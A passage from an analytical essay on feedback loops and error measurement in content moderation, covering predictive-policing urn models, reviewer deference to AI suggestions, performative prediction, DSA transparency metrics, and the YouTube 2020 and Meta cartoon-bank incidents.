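This result applies to the very long run. If the urn keeps every ball, then, ignoring chance, A's stock of balls must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion (9¹⁰) before B's share of visits rises from 50% to 90%. Discarding old data makes the loop much faster. If each round of visits depends only on the previous round's discoveries, the ratio of B's visits to A's grows by 10% a round, and B's share reaches 90% after 23 rounds. A platform that retrains only on recent posts, perhaps to keep up with new slang, is closer to this faster case.

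Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there.

Residents also report crimes themselves, whether or not an officer is nearby, and these reports weaken the loop. Let a be district A's true share of crime, and let A be the district with less crime. Let κ be the combined rate of reports from both districts divided by the difference between their discovery rates, after multiplying each by the weight it has in the data. A's final share of visits is

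(1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − aκ )

For crime rates of 10% and 11%, and reports that reflect those rates accurately, the formula gives these results for B:

| Weight of reports in the data | B's final share of visits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4% (correct) |

Even a few outside reports prevent a complete runaway, but B's share stays too high as long as discoveries count at all.

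The remedy is to adjust discoveries for how often police visit each area. Suppose the police make 900 visits to A and 100 to B, and discover 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The raw counts suggest that A has about eight times as much crime. Dividing by visits gives 0.10 and 0.11, which are the true rates. Ensign and colleagues do much the same thing by discarding records at random. Since 90% of visits go to A, they discard 90% of the discoveries there and 10% of those in B. That leaves about 9 and 9.9, the same ratio. In their simulations, the corrected urn model approached the right split. PredPol, a commercial policing program, fluctuated around it when they filtered its input in the same way.

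### Review slots shared by two languages

Suppose a platform divides its reviewers' time between posts in two languages, giving more time to the language with more confirmed violations last month. Review slots then correspond to visits, confirmed violations to discoveries, and user reports to calls from residents. If one language starts with more slots, its speakers will seem to break the rules more often, and a small real difference in violation rates could lead to a large difference in review time.

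The analogy fails in several places. An officer in the urn model discovers crime at a constant rate, but reviewers usually read the highest-scoring posts first. As a language gets more review slots, its reviewers move on to less suspicious posts and confirm fewer violations per slot, which slows the loop. But more labels in a language should also improve its classifier, so reviewers waste less time on innocent posts, which speeds up the loop. User reports may also depend on past attention, because people who never get an answer may stop reporting.

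The correction does not carry over directly either, because dividing confirmed violations by review slots gives the precision of the flags in each language, not the amount of abuse. A language with a poor classifier could have a lot of abuse but few confirmed violations per slot. Unlike the police, however, a platform stores every post, so it can estimate the amount of abuse by having reviewers label a random sample in each language.

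Some languages get less moderation than others. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimated how much exposure to hateful tweets the reported numbers of moderators could prevent. Staffing was enough to make a meaningful difference in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were "effectively unmoderated". Staffing therefore did not match need, but past discoveries may not have been the reason. A company could produce the same pattern by hiring mainly for its most profitable markets.

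### Reviewers who follow the model

Human review can break a loop only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the model. When they see its answer first, they often go along with it.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label quotations from community conversations by theme. When annotators didn't see the labels suggested by GPT-4, a language model, the majority choices of five annotators matched 40% of those labels. When they did see them, the match was between 81% and 87%. Annotators assigned one theme to 4 quotations without suggestions and to 19 with them.

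This influence also inflates the model's measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels GPT-4 had influenced. A platform that tests its classifier on reviewers' decisions could see a similar rise and wrongly conclude that the classifier had improved. Professional moderators applying a detailed rule may defer less than the study's annotators, who were crowdworkers with no special training labeling subjective themes.

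Deferring to a model does more harm the more often the model is wrong. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had 450 people report illegal posts and choose which German law each one broke. Some saw one AI suggestion with a short reason, while others saw arguments for and against several laws.

| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
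|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

If these figures held, a single suggestion would produce more correct answers overall whenever the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. The gap between 86.7% and 82.0% could be due to chance, though, so the true break-even point may be quite different. A platform that cared only about the average accuracy of its labels might choose the single suggestion, which is also faster. But people shown a single suggestion would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, the kind that a feedback loop can amplify.

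Deferring to AI suggestions can also improve people's judgments. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people judge disputes between customers and businesses. Suggestions presented as coming from an AI weakened or removed most of the participants' biases towards the more powerful party, though they strengthened one bias and introduced another. The suggestions actually came from experienced moderators, so they were probably better than an average classifier's.

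*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces how an error passed from people to a model and then to other people. Fifty participants looked briefly at groups of faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants, who had shown no overall bias beforehand, gave their own answer for each group before seeing the model's. By the last block of trials, they chose "sad" 61% of the time. When people saw other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow.

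The amplification depended on how noisy the labels were. When the labels were accurate except for 3% switched towards "sad", the model ended up with a 3% bias. When the labels were random with the same 3% tilt, it classified every group as sad. If the same holds in moderation, a small bias among reviewers would skew a model more under a vague rule, where reviewers often disagree, than under a clear one. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on the new participants' answers, so they measured one turn of the loop and not whether the bias would keep growing.

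### A loop that improved the labels

Reviewers and models can also correct each other. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Google researchers on a large video platform. Reviewers had to identify which of hundreds of detailed policies a video broke, and exactly where, without time to watch everything. In the experiment, a model trained on earlier labels suggested where to look.

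The first version of the hints showed reviewers a graph of the model's scores along the video's timeline. On ordinary traffic, it raised the precision of reviewers' decisions by 9.8% and recall by 1.4% compared with reviews without hints. A second version marked suspicious segments, which reviewers could accept or reject. Adding it raised precision by another 10.0% and recall by another 5.6%, and reviewers marked 24% more segments per video.

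The extra labels went back into training. Over three months, the number of violation examples in three policy areas grew by 12% to 13%, and the models' scores on a combined measure of precision and recall rose by 5% to 9%. The reject button also helped fill a gap in the labels. Previously, the researchers treated unmarked segments as harmless, even though the reviewer might not have watched them.

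Here the system's decisions changed the data used to update the model, as in a harmful loop, but the errors shrank. One likely reason is that the hints added to what reviewers looked at without limiting it. In the second version, 56% of the segments reviewers marked did not overlap with any hint. Reviewers accepted only 35% of the hints, close to the 40% precision the researchers had designed for. The researchers also tested the models on labels collected without hints, which avoids the inflated scores that Schroeder and colleagues found. They judged the reviewers against experts who looked beyond the hints.

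The evidence that the hints helped is stronger for the reviewers than for the models. Deodhar and colleagues do not report a comparison with models trained for the same three months without hints, so some of the models' gain may come from ordinary label collection. The acceptance rate is only weak evidence that reviewers judged the hints carefully, because accepting a random third of them would produce nearly the same rate.

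### When the model changes what it predicts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of models that affect what they predict. Their opening example is a bank that expects a customer to default, charges a higher interest rate because of the risk, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the population that results from using a model with settings θ. Each retraining finds the best model for the population that the previous model produced:

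θ(t + 1) = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

Here, loss means the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise. Retraining is certain to settle down if the loss is suitably well behaved and

ε < γ / β

ε measures how much the population changes when the model changes. β measures how sensitive training is to changes in the data. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and a sharper curve limits how far the model moves when the data change. Each retraining moves the model at most εβ/γ times as far as the one before. If that ratio is 0.5, successive moves might be 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the model approaches a point where retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at that point performatively stable.

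A model can stop changing when it is retrained and still have enlarged an error. "Performative Prediction" gives an example about a biased coin that also fits reviewers who defer to a score. Suppose reviewers uphold half of all reports on average, but 20 percentage points more for one group of users and 20 points fewer for another. Suppose also that each point by which the model's prediction differs from the average moves the reviewers' uphold rate another 0.2 points in the same direction. The first model, trained on unassisted labels, predicts a difference of 20 points from the average. Retraining raises this to 24, then 24.8, and it settles at 25, which is 20 / (1 − 0.2). The model now predicts the labels as accurately as it can, but a fifth of the 25-point difference exists only because reviewers followed it.

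Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the population it creates. In this example, the optimal model is even worse than the stable one. It predicts a difference of 33 points between the groups, because stronger predictions make the reviewers easier to predict. A platform that aimed for agreement with reviewers would therefore do best by exaggerating the difference.

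Retraining may also never settle on a stable model. Suppose spammers abandon a phrase as soon as a filter blocks it. The next training set contains only innocent uses, so the new model allows the phrase and the spammers come back. The filter then switches between blocking and allowing the phrase each time it is retrained. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a similar problem in lending, using 18,357 real credit records. Applicants could alter details such as their number of open credit lines without becoming any more likely to repay. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could alter these details only a little, but never settled when they could alter them a lot.

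These results don't show which case a real platform is in, because that depends on how strongly its users and reviewers respond. The original proof also requires a loss that curves upwards in the model's parameters, which is not generally true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces this requirement with a condition on the model's predictions, under which retraining at least gets close to a stable model. All these results assume that the platform can see the correct label for every post. Valdrighi and colleagues showed that with selective labels, retraining can go badly wrong even if nobody's behaviour changes.

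Users can change the data by leaving. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) calls this a sampling feedback loop and gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using a product that works badly for them. Suppose 1,000 posts a month use a dialect word, and 100 of them are abusive. The platform wrongly removes many of the innocent posts, and half of the innocent users leave, while the abusive ones stay. Now 100 of 550 posts are abusive, up from 10% to 18%. If half of the remaining innocent users leave as well, the rate reaches 31%. Each time the model is retrained, it will estimate a higher chance of abuse for posts containing the word, and the estimate will be accurate for the posts that remain. Testing the model on current posts would therefore not reveal that the platform had driven users away.

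## How can anyone tell which way a platform errs?

To tell whether a platform's errors are growing, someone has to measure them, but most of the numbers platforms publish measure activity instead. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls counts of removals and appeals operational metrics, which a platform can read directly from its logs. Evaluation metrics, such as precision, recall and prevalence, also require people to check a sample of posts against the rules.

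### A spike in nudity removals

In one quarter of late 2024, Meta acted against 66.6 million pieces of nudity and sexual content, about twice as many as in the quarter before. Davy considers whether users posted more of it, Meta's systems got better at finding it, or the systems began removing posts that broke no rules. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled, so some of the extra removals were probably wrong.

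That still doesn't show whether Meta had become less careful. Suppose it wrongly removed 2 million of 33 million posts in the earlier quarter and 4 million of 66 million in the later one. Wrongful removals doubled, but precision stayed at 94%. If wrongful removals had instead risen to 10 million, precision would have fallen to 85%, and the appeals could look the same if few of the additional people affected appealed.

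Davy points out that Facebook received advice on this problem in 2019, when independent experts it had commissioned to write a report urged it to publish precision and recall and warned against using reversals on appeal as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally. Meta published its first overall precision figures in December 2025, but they cover all removals together and start too late to explain the spike.

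Counts can also change sharply because a platform starts counting different things. TikTok (2025) reported removing about 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025. The figure for the second half was about 112 million, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, but it included comments for the first time. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study, found that Snapchat's count of user reports of illegal content fell from 760,000 a month to about 1,000 when the company began counting only those sent through a special form.

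### The first standardised European reports

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation every six months. Early reports varied widely in format. Common templates took effect in July 2025, and platforms published the first reports using them in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. In the templates, platforms report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, which partly addresses Davy's complaint that the law requires the wrong numbers.

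In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The last column below, which the platforms did not report, shows what share of the tested posts must have broken the rules if a platform's three figures all describe the same set of posts.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking posts |
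|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3% to 11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | none possible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
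| YouTube (advertisements) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 1.00 even though its recall is 52%, because most posts break no rules. If 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, software with Facebook's precision and recall catches 520 of them, misses 480 and wrongly flags about 22 other posts. That is about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, an accuracy of 99.95%.

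The same reasoning works backwards. Write a for accuracy, p for precision, r for recall and b for the share of tested posts that broke the rules. Missed violations make up b × (1 − r) of all the posts, and wrongly flagged posts make up b × r × (1 − p) / p. Together these are all the mistakes, or 1 − a, so

b = (1 − a) / ((1 − r) + r × (1 − p) / p)

For TikTok, this gives 0.082 / 0.085, or about 96%. But TikTok removed only about 0.5% of the videos uploaded worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, so it can't have calculated its three figures from a fair sample of everything posted. It probably used posts it had already acted on. Pinterest and X also seem to have tested their systems mainly on rule-breaking posts, whereas the figures for Facebook and Instagram fit a sample of mostly innocent posts.

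Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all describe the same set of posts. Precision of 94% means wrongly flagged posts are at most 6% of the total, and recall of 95% means missed violations are at most 5%. Mistakes therefore can't exceed 11% of posts, so accuracy must be at least 89%. Snapchat may have calculated the figures from different samples or defined one of them unusually.

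### What recall leaves out

To calculate recall, a platform needs to know how many posts broke the rules, including those that nobody found. It can estimate this number from a random sample, or avoid the problem by counting only the violations that were found. Suppose software removes 520 of 1,000 rule-breaking posts, reviewers remove another 35 after users report them, and 445 stay up. Recall is 52% if the platform counts all 1,000 posts, but 94% if it counts only the 555 that were found. Different definitions alone could therefore produce a gap as wide as the one between Facebook and TikTok.

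Trujillo and colleagues do not list the platforms' definitions, but Mobile Marketing Reads offers a clue to TikTok's. It reports that TikTok handles 93.8% of violating content automatically, without prior human review, and later confirms 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. These figures match TikTok's recall and precision. If "violating content" means only the violations TikTok found, missed posts don't lower its recall, which is then similar to the proactive rate that Facebook once advertised.

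YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content probably reflects a mistake or an unusual definition. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on user content that it took on its own initiative in the EU that half-year. If all of those were automated and 86% were correct, a recall of 0.15% would mean that YouTube had about 17 billion violations, or 36 for each of its 479 million monthly accounts in the EU. The accuracy of 98.92% isn't evidence that the system works well, because a system that removed nothing would have the same accuracy at the implied base rate.

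Comparing platforms by recall could therefore make the ones that measure it honestly look worse. Facebook's 52% may come from a harder and more useful test than TikTok's 94%.

### Faults in the European data

Platforms must also send an entry to a public EU database for each moderation decision that restricts a user's content or account. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presented the new templates as a way to check the reports against the database at scale. Trujillo and colleagues did so for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules:

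| Platform | Actions in the report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube (user content) | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.2 million |

The two sources should agree, but for YouTube and LinkedIn they differ by a factor of more than 25. Meta reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of its decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual and reportedly made them on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

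Gaps in the platforms' reporting make it harder to see where errors occur. Platforms were supposed to report accuracy, precision and recall for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered them all. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead. YouTube also gave ranges where the template asked for averages. The Danish centre found that platforms had put about 240 million decisions into vague "other" categories.

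*From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram's data under the DSA, treats inconsistencies like these as possible signs of misreporting or failures of governance. They may also arise because separate teams prepare the database entries and the reports. Trujillo and colleagues suspect this happened at X, which scored worst of the eight for its database entries but among the best for its reports. Either way, the inconsistent counts show that platforms published numbers without basic checks. That is a reason for caution about the precision and recall figures, which outsiders can't check at all, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

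### Two precision figures from Meta

Meta reported precision in Europe of 96% on Facebook and 97% on Instagram for the second half of 2025. For the third quarter of that year, it reported worldwide precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The worldwide averages for mid-2026 were also below the European figures, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. For Instagram, the 2025 figures mean that about 3 in every 100 removals were mistakes in Europe, and up to 13 in every 100 worldwide.

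Part of the difference may be that Meta moderates better in the EU than elsewhere, since it has more reviewers for some languages than others. In addition, the European figures cover only automated moderation, while the worldwide figures cover all removals.

That second difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that software made 81% of the removals of unpaid content in the EU in the first half of 2025. If 96% of those removals were correct, and 90% of all removals were correct, then only 64% of the remaining removals, which involved people, would have been correct.

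Meta may also have used different tests of correctness. Its earlier European reports gave an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. For Facebook and Instagram together, it was 4.1% in the first half of 2025, which leaves 95.9%, very close to the precision Meta reported for the next half-year. This may be a coincidence, but if Meta still counts only reversed decisions as mistakes in its European figures, it leaves out every wrongful removal that nobody corrected. Meta cautioned that it doesn't restore every post removed in error, and that a restored post wasn't necessarily removed in error.

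The 4.1% also depended on what Meta included. For ordinary posts on Facebook, the overturn rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, so every language was above the overall figure. The overall figure was probably lower because it included accounts. Facebook closed about 109 million accounts in the EU in that half-year, nearly all automatically and mostly for breaking its rules on genuine accounts, and restored fewer than 1% of them after a complaint. So many uncontested closures of fake accounts could keep the overall rate low even if the error rate for posts were much higher.

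Which way Facebook errs can depend on the precision figure used. At 52% recall, the software misses 480 of every 1,000 violations. It also wrongly flags about 22 innocent posts if its precision is 96%, or about 58 if it is 90%. Misses are more numerous in both cases. But if a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, the 22 count as 198 misses and the 58 as 522. Facebook then errs mainly towards leaving too much up at 96% precision, and slightly towards removing too much at 90%. Human reviewers presumably catch some of the 480, so Facebook's overall recall is higher than the software's.

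### Why reversal rates mislead

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that were overturned. It is the easiest evidence of wrongful removal to find, and it varies enormously. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati compiled these figures from the platforms' EU reports for the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Complaints per month | Reversed, fully or partly | Median time to decide |
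|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 24,630 | 69% | 7 hours |
| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 40% | 0.2 hours |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| Pinterest | 55,237 | 28% | 7.3 hours |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 27% | 4 hours |
| Snapchat | 21,321 | 12% | 11 hours |
| X | 105,156 | 6% | 104 hours |

X's reversal rate is low partly because about 71% of the complaints had not led to a decision. X reversed about 21% of the decided cases. Even a genuinely low rate would be ambiguous, because a platform can achieve one by removing posts carefully or by rejecting good appeals. Instagram's median decision time of 12 minutes raises the question of how closely anyone reviewed the appeals, but it is unclear from the reports whether people or software decided them.

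Instagram's 40% does not mean that 40% of its removals were wrong, because people who appeal are not a fair sample of people whose posts were removed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 50,000 authors appeal and 20,000 of them win, a reversal rate of 40%. The overall error rate depends almost entirely on the 950,000 removals that nobody appealed:

| Error rate among removals nobody appealed | Wrongful removals in total | Overall error rate |
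|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000 | 2% |
| 5% | 67,500 | 6.75% |
| 40% | 400,000 | 40% |
| 60% | 590,000 | 59% |

The first two rows are plausible if most users who didn't appeal knew they had broken the rules, as spammers usually do. The last row could describe a platform whose innocent users don't know they can appeal, or have stopped expecting an answer. The table is also based on the assumption that the platform decides every appeal correctly. If reviewers repeat the original mistake, the true error rate is higher in every row.

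Facebook's EU report for the first half of 2025 allows the same calculation with real numbers. Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts, received 2.25 million complaints about those removals and restored 0.79 million posts. The reversal rate was therefore 35% of complaints, but only 3.3% of removals. Taken alone, these figures fit any overall error rate from about 3% to 94%.

The reversal rate can even rank problems in the wrong order. The following figures are from the same report:

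| Rule | Posts removed | Complaints | Posts restored | Restored, as a share of complaints | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% | 7.6% |

Facebook restored the same share of removals, 2.5%, under its cybersecurity and hateful conduct rules. Reversal rates alone would make the cybersecurity removals look eight times as bad, because users complained about only one in 38 of them, compared with about one in five removals for hateful conduct. The true error rates may differ from each other and from 2.5%. The shares are also approximate, because some of the complaints concern removals from before the reporting period.

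For similar reasons, a large number of reversals is hard to interpret. In February 2026, the European Commission announced that users had overturned nearly 50 million moderation decisions in two years with the help of the DSA. According to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*, the figure supported the Commission's argument that the law is not a tool of censorship. The figure suggests that the right to appeal has practical value, but it would also rise if platforms removed more innocent posts.

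### Complaints about posts left up

Under the DSA, a person who reports a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, and these complaints give some evidence of under-enforcement. Facebook received 1.94 million such complaints about ordinary content in the first half of 2025 and then removed the content in 190,252 cases, or 9.8%. People who contested the removal of their own posts succeeded more often, and Facebook restored 786,034 posts.

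Wrongful removals and misses may not lead to complaints equally often, so these figures don't establish that Facebook made four times as many wrongful removals as misses. Facebook normally tells an author when it removes a post, so the author has a reason to complain. A missed violation produces a complaint only if somebody sees the post, recognises the problem, reports it and then objects to the answer. If 5% of wrongful removals led to a successful complaint but only 0.5% of misses did, the 786,034 successful complaints about removals and 190,252 about misses would correspond to about 16 million wrongful removals and 38 million misses. Those percentages are invented, but they show that misses could outnumber wrongful removals.

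Users who lose a complaint can take it to an out-of-court dispute body certified by an EU country. These bodies are useful because somebody other than the platform judges the case, but even fewer people use them. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, followed 301 reports of criminal content on five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. It made 134 internal complaints and brought 50 cases before four dispute bodies.

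HateAid chose content it considered criminal, so its cases test whether platforms leave up too much but can't show how often they remove innocent posts. A dispute body that hears mainly from suspended users would have the opposite limitation. In either case, the share of disputes that users win isn't the platform's error rate, because it covers an even more selective group of cases.

### How prevalence is measured

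Prevalence avoids the problem of who complains, because the platform chooses which views its reviewers label. The simplest method is to pick them at random, but that is an expensive way to find rare violations. Suppose true prevalence is 0.2% and a platform wants to estimate it to within 0.005 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of views it must label is

n = 1.96² × 0.002 × 0.998 / 0.00005² ≈ 3.1 million

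A platform can reduce this by taking more of its sample from suspicious posts and correcting for that afterwards. Suppose 10,000 of a million views are of posts with high classifier scores. Reviewers label 1,000 of these and find 150 violations, then label 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find one. The platform would then estimate 1,500 violating views among the high-scoring ones (15% of 10,000) and 990 among the rest (0.1% of 990,000). The total is 2,490, a prevalence of about 0.25%. Without the correction, the result would be 151 out of 2,000, or 7.6%.

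The method saves work, but its estimate depends heavily on a few judgements. If the reviewer had decided that the one low-scoring post was allowed, the estimate would have fallen from 0.25% to 0.15%. A real platform would use a bigger sample, but each violation among the low-scoring posts would still represent many views.

Reviewers' mistakes also affect the result. If true prevalence is π, reviewers recognise a share s of violating views and wrongly label a share q of innocent ones, then

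measured prevalence = π × s + (1 − π) × q

Suppose 0.1% of views are of violating posts. Reviewers recognise 70% of these views and wrongly label one innocent view in 10,000, so they report a prevalence of 0.08%. The platform then trains them to recognise 90%, and the reported figure rises to 0.10%, although users are seeing the same things. Bad training could have the same effect. If reviewers still recognised 70% of violations but wrongly labelled three innocent views in 10,000, the result would also be 0.10%. Violations are so rare that even a tiny rate of mistakes on innocent views can noticeably change the reported prevalence.

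Meta has reported changes of about this size. Its estimate of the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06% to 0.07% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.09% to 0.11% in the fourth. Meta again cited reviewer training and workflows, and wrote only that prevalence "appeared to increase". That explanation is plausible, but readers can't confirm it from the published ranges, or tell whether the new labels are better than the old ones. If the same reviewers check removals, the new training would change measured precision too. Stricter reviewers would raise both measured prevalence and measured precision, because they would label more of the viewed posts as violations and approve more of the removals.

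On Facebook, violent and graphic content fell from 0.19%–0.20% of views to 0.15%–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to adjustments to its detection technology. By the second quarter of 2026 it was back up to 0.20%–0.21%, which Meta attributed to real-world events. Outsiders see only the figures and have to take Meta's word for the reasons.

Meta could check whether the labels or the content had changed by having retrained reviewers relabel some of the views they had labelled in an earlier quarter. If nudity prevalence in the old Instagram views also came out at 0.09% to 0.11%, the labels had changed and the content probably had not. If it still came out at 0.06% to 0.07%, people were seeing more nudity. The same check would be useful now that Meta has begun using AI to help measure prevalence.

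## When do platforms remove too much, and does the error spread?

A precision figure may show that a platform removes innocent posts, but not why. Individual incidents are more useful for finding the cause, because the company or an outside body sometimes explains what went wrong. One mistake can affect thousands of people, but it counts as a feedback loop only if it also makes later mistakes more likely, and there is much less evidence of that.

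### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube cut staffing in some of its offices because of the coronavirus. Its software normally passed suspicious videos to people for a decision, but YouTube announced that it would temporarily remove some without human review. On 16 March 2020, YouTube warned that this might remove some content by accident (YouTube, 2021).

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains why the company let software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some would not break its rules. Removing only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check would have kept decisions accurate but left more rule-breaking videos up. YouTube accepted less accurate removals for violent extremism and child safety in particular. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 in one quarter, according to TheWrap's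 *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Appeals, as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

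The removal counts come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeal counts from the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*, and the reinstatement counts from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. All three are press reports on YouTube's quarterly data. The counts are consistent with YouTube's statement that appeals stayed below 3% of removals while the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube also wrote that removals more than doubled, but the counts show that they increased by a factor of about 1.9.

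The first quarter is an imperfect baseline because the new policy began two weeks before the quarter ended. The previous quarter is no better, because YouTube removed fewer videos then than in any quarter since 2017, according to Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* also records that the company later revised its reinstatement figures for that quarter.

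The extra removals were probably much less accurate than the usual ones. Appeals rose by about 159,000 from the previous quarter, and reinstatements rose by about 120,000. If the usual kinds of appeal succeeded as often as before, about three-quarters of the additional appeals succeeded. YouTube also assigned more staff to appeals, which may have changed some outcomes.

The true number of wrongful removals was probably far above 161,000. YouTube says that in a normal quarter, its reviewers approve millions of videos that software has flagged. In spring 2020, many flagged videos never reached a reviewer, and YouTube removed 5.3 million more videos than in the quarter before. Wrongful removals could therefore have numbered in the millions, although YouTube did not necessarily remove everything its software flagged. Three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, so many of their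 owners may not have bothered to appeal.

This episode meets the first two parts of the loop test in principle. YouTube says human review trains its models and makes them more accurate over time, so sending reviewers home changed the data that shaped later decisions. That change would have made the error larger only if YouTube then trained its models on the unreviewed removals as if they were confirmed violations. YouTube has not published enough to show whether it did.

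YouTube's decision to accept more wrongful removals is enough to explain the jump itself, without a feedback loop. The jump came in the first full quarter under the new policy. A loop would more likely have produced a gradual rise as YouTube retrained its models.

By September 2020, YouTube was bringing human reviewers back. Tubefilter reported that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, had told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people. For a later quarter, Google's *Transparency Report* lists 9,456,987 removed videos, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements. The appeal success rate was 15%, lower than even the rate in early 2020. This is consistent with the errors having come from a temporary setting, but the evidence is weak because a larger share of owners appealed in the later quarter, about 5%, and the additional appeals may have been weaker.

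YouTube also limited the damage to accounts by no longer issuing strikes for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke a rule. It closed nearly two million channels, not significantly more than in the previous quarter, according to the BBC. Withholding strikes may have helped keep that number down, but more than 90% of the closures were for spam, scams or misleading content, so most of them might have happened anyway.

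### The Colombian cartoon

A mistaken entry in a matching bank can remove far more posts than a mistaken decision about one post. After a Meta reviewer wrongly banked the cartoon of Colombian policemen, software removed copies of it across Facebook. Users appealed 215 of these removals and 98% of the appeals succeeded, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case.

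The appeals did not correct the bank because each one concerned a single copy. Granting an appeal restored that copy but did not change the bank entry, which was a separate record, so the software kept removing other copies.

Meta did have a system that looked for banked images with many successful appeals. It sent an alert about the cartoon to an engineering team around the time Meta removed the Colombian user's post in January 2022. A month later, Meta had still not reviewed the entry, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told anyone responsible for deciding if the cartoon broke a rule. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022), no single team ran all the banks and some teams had better auditing systems than others, which likely explains the delay.

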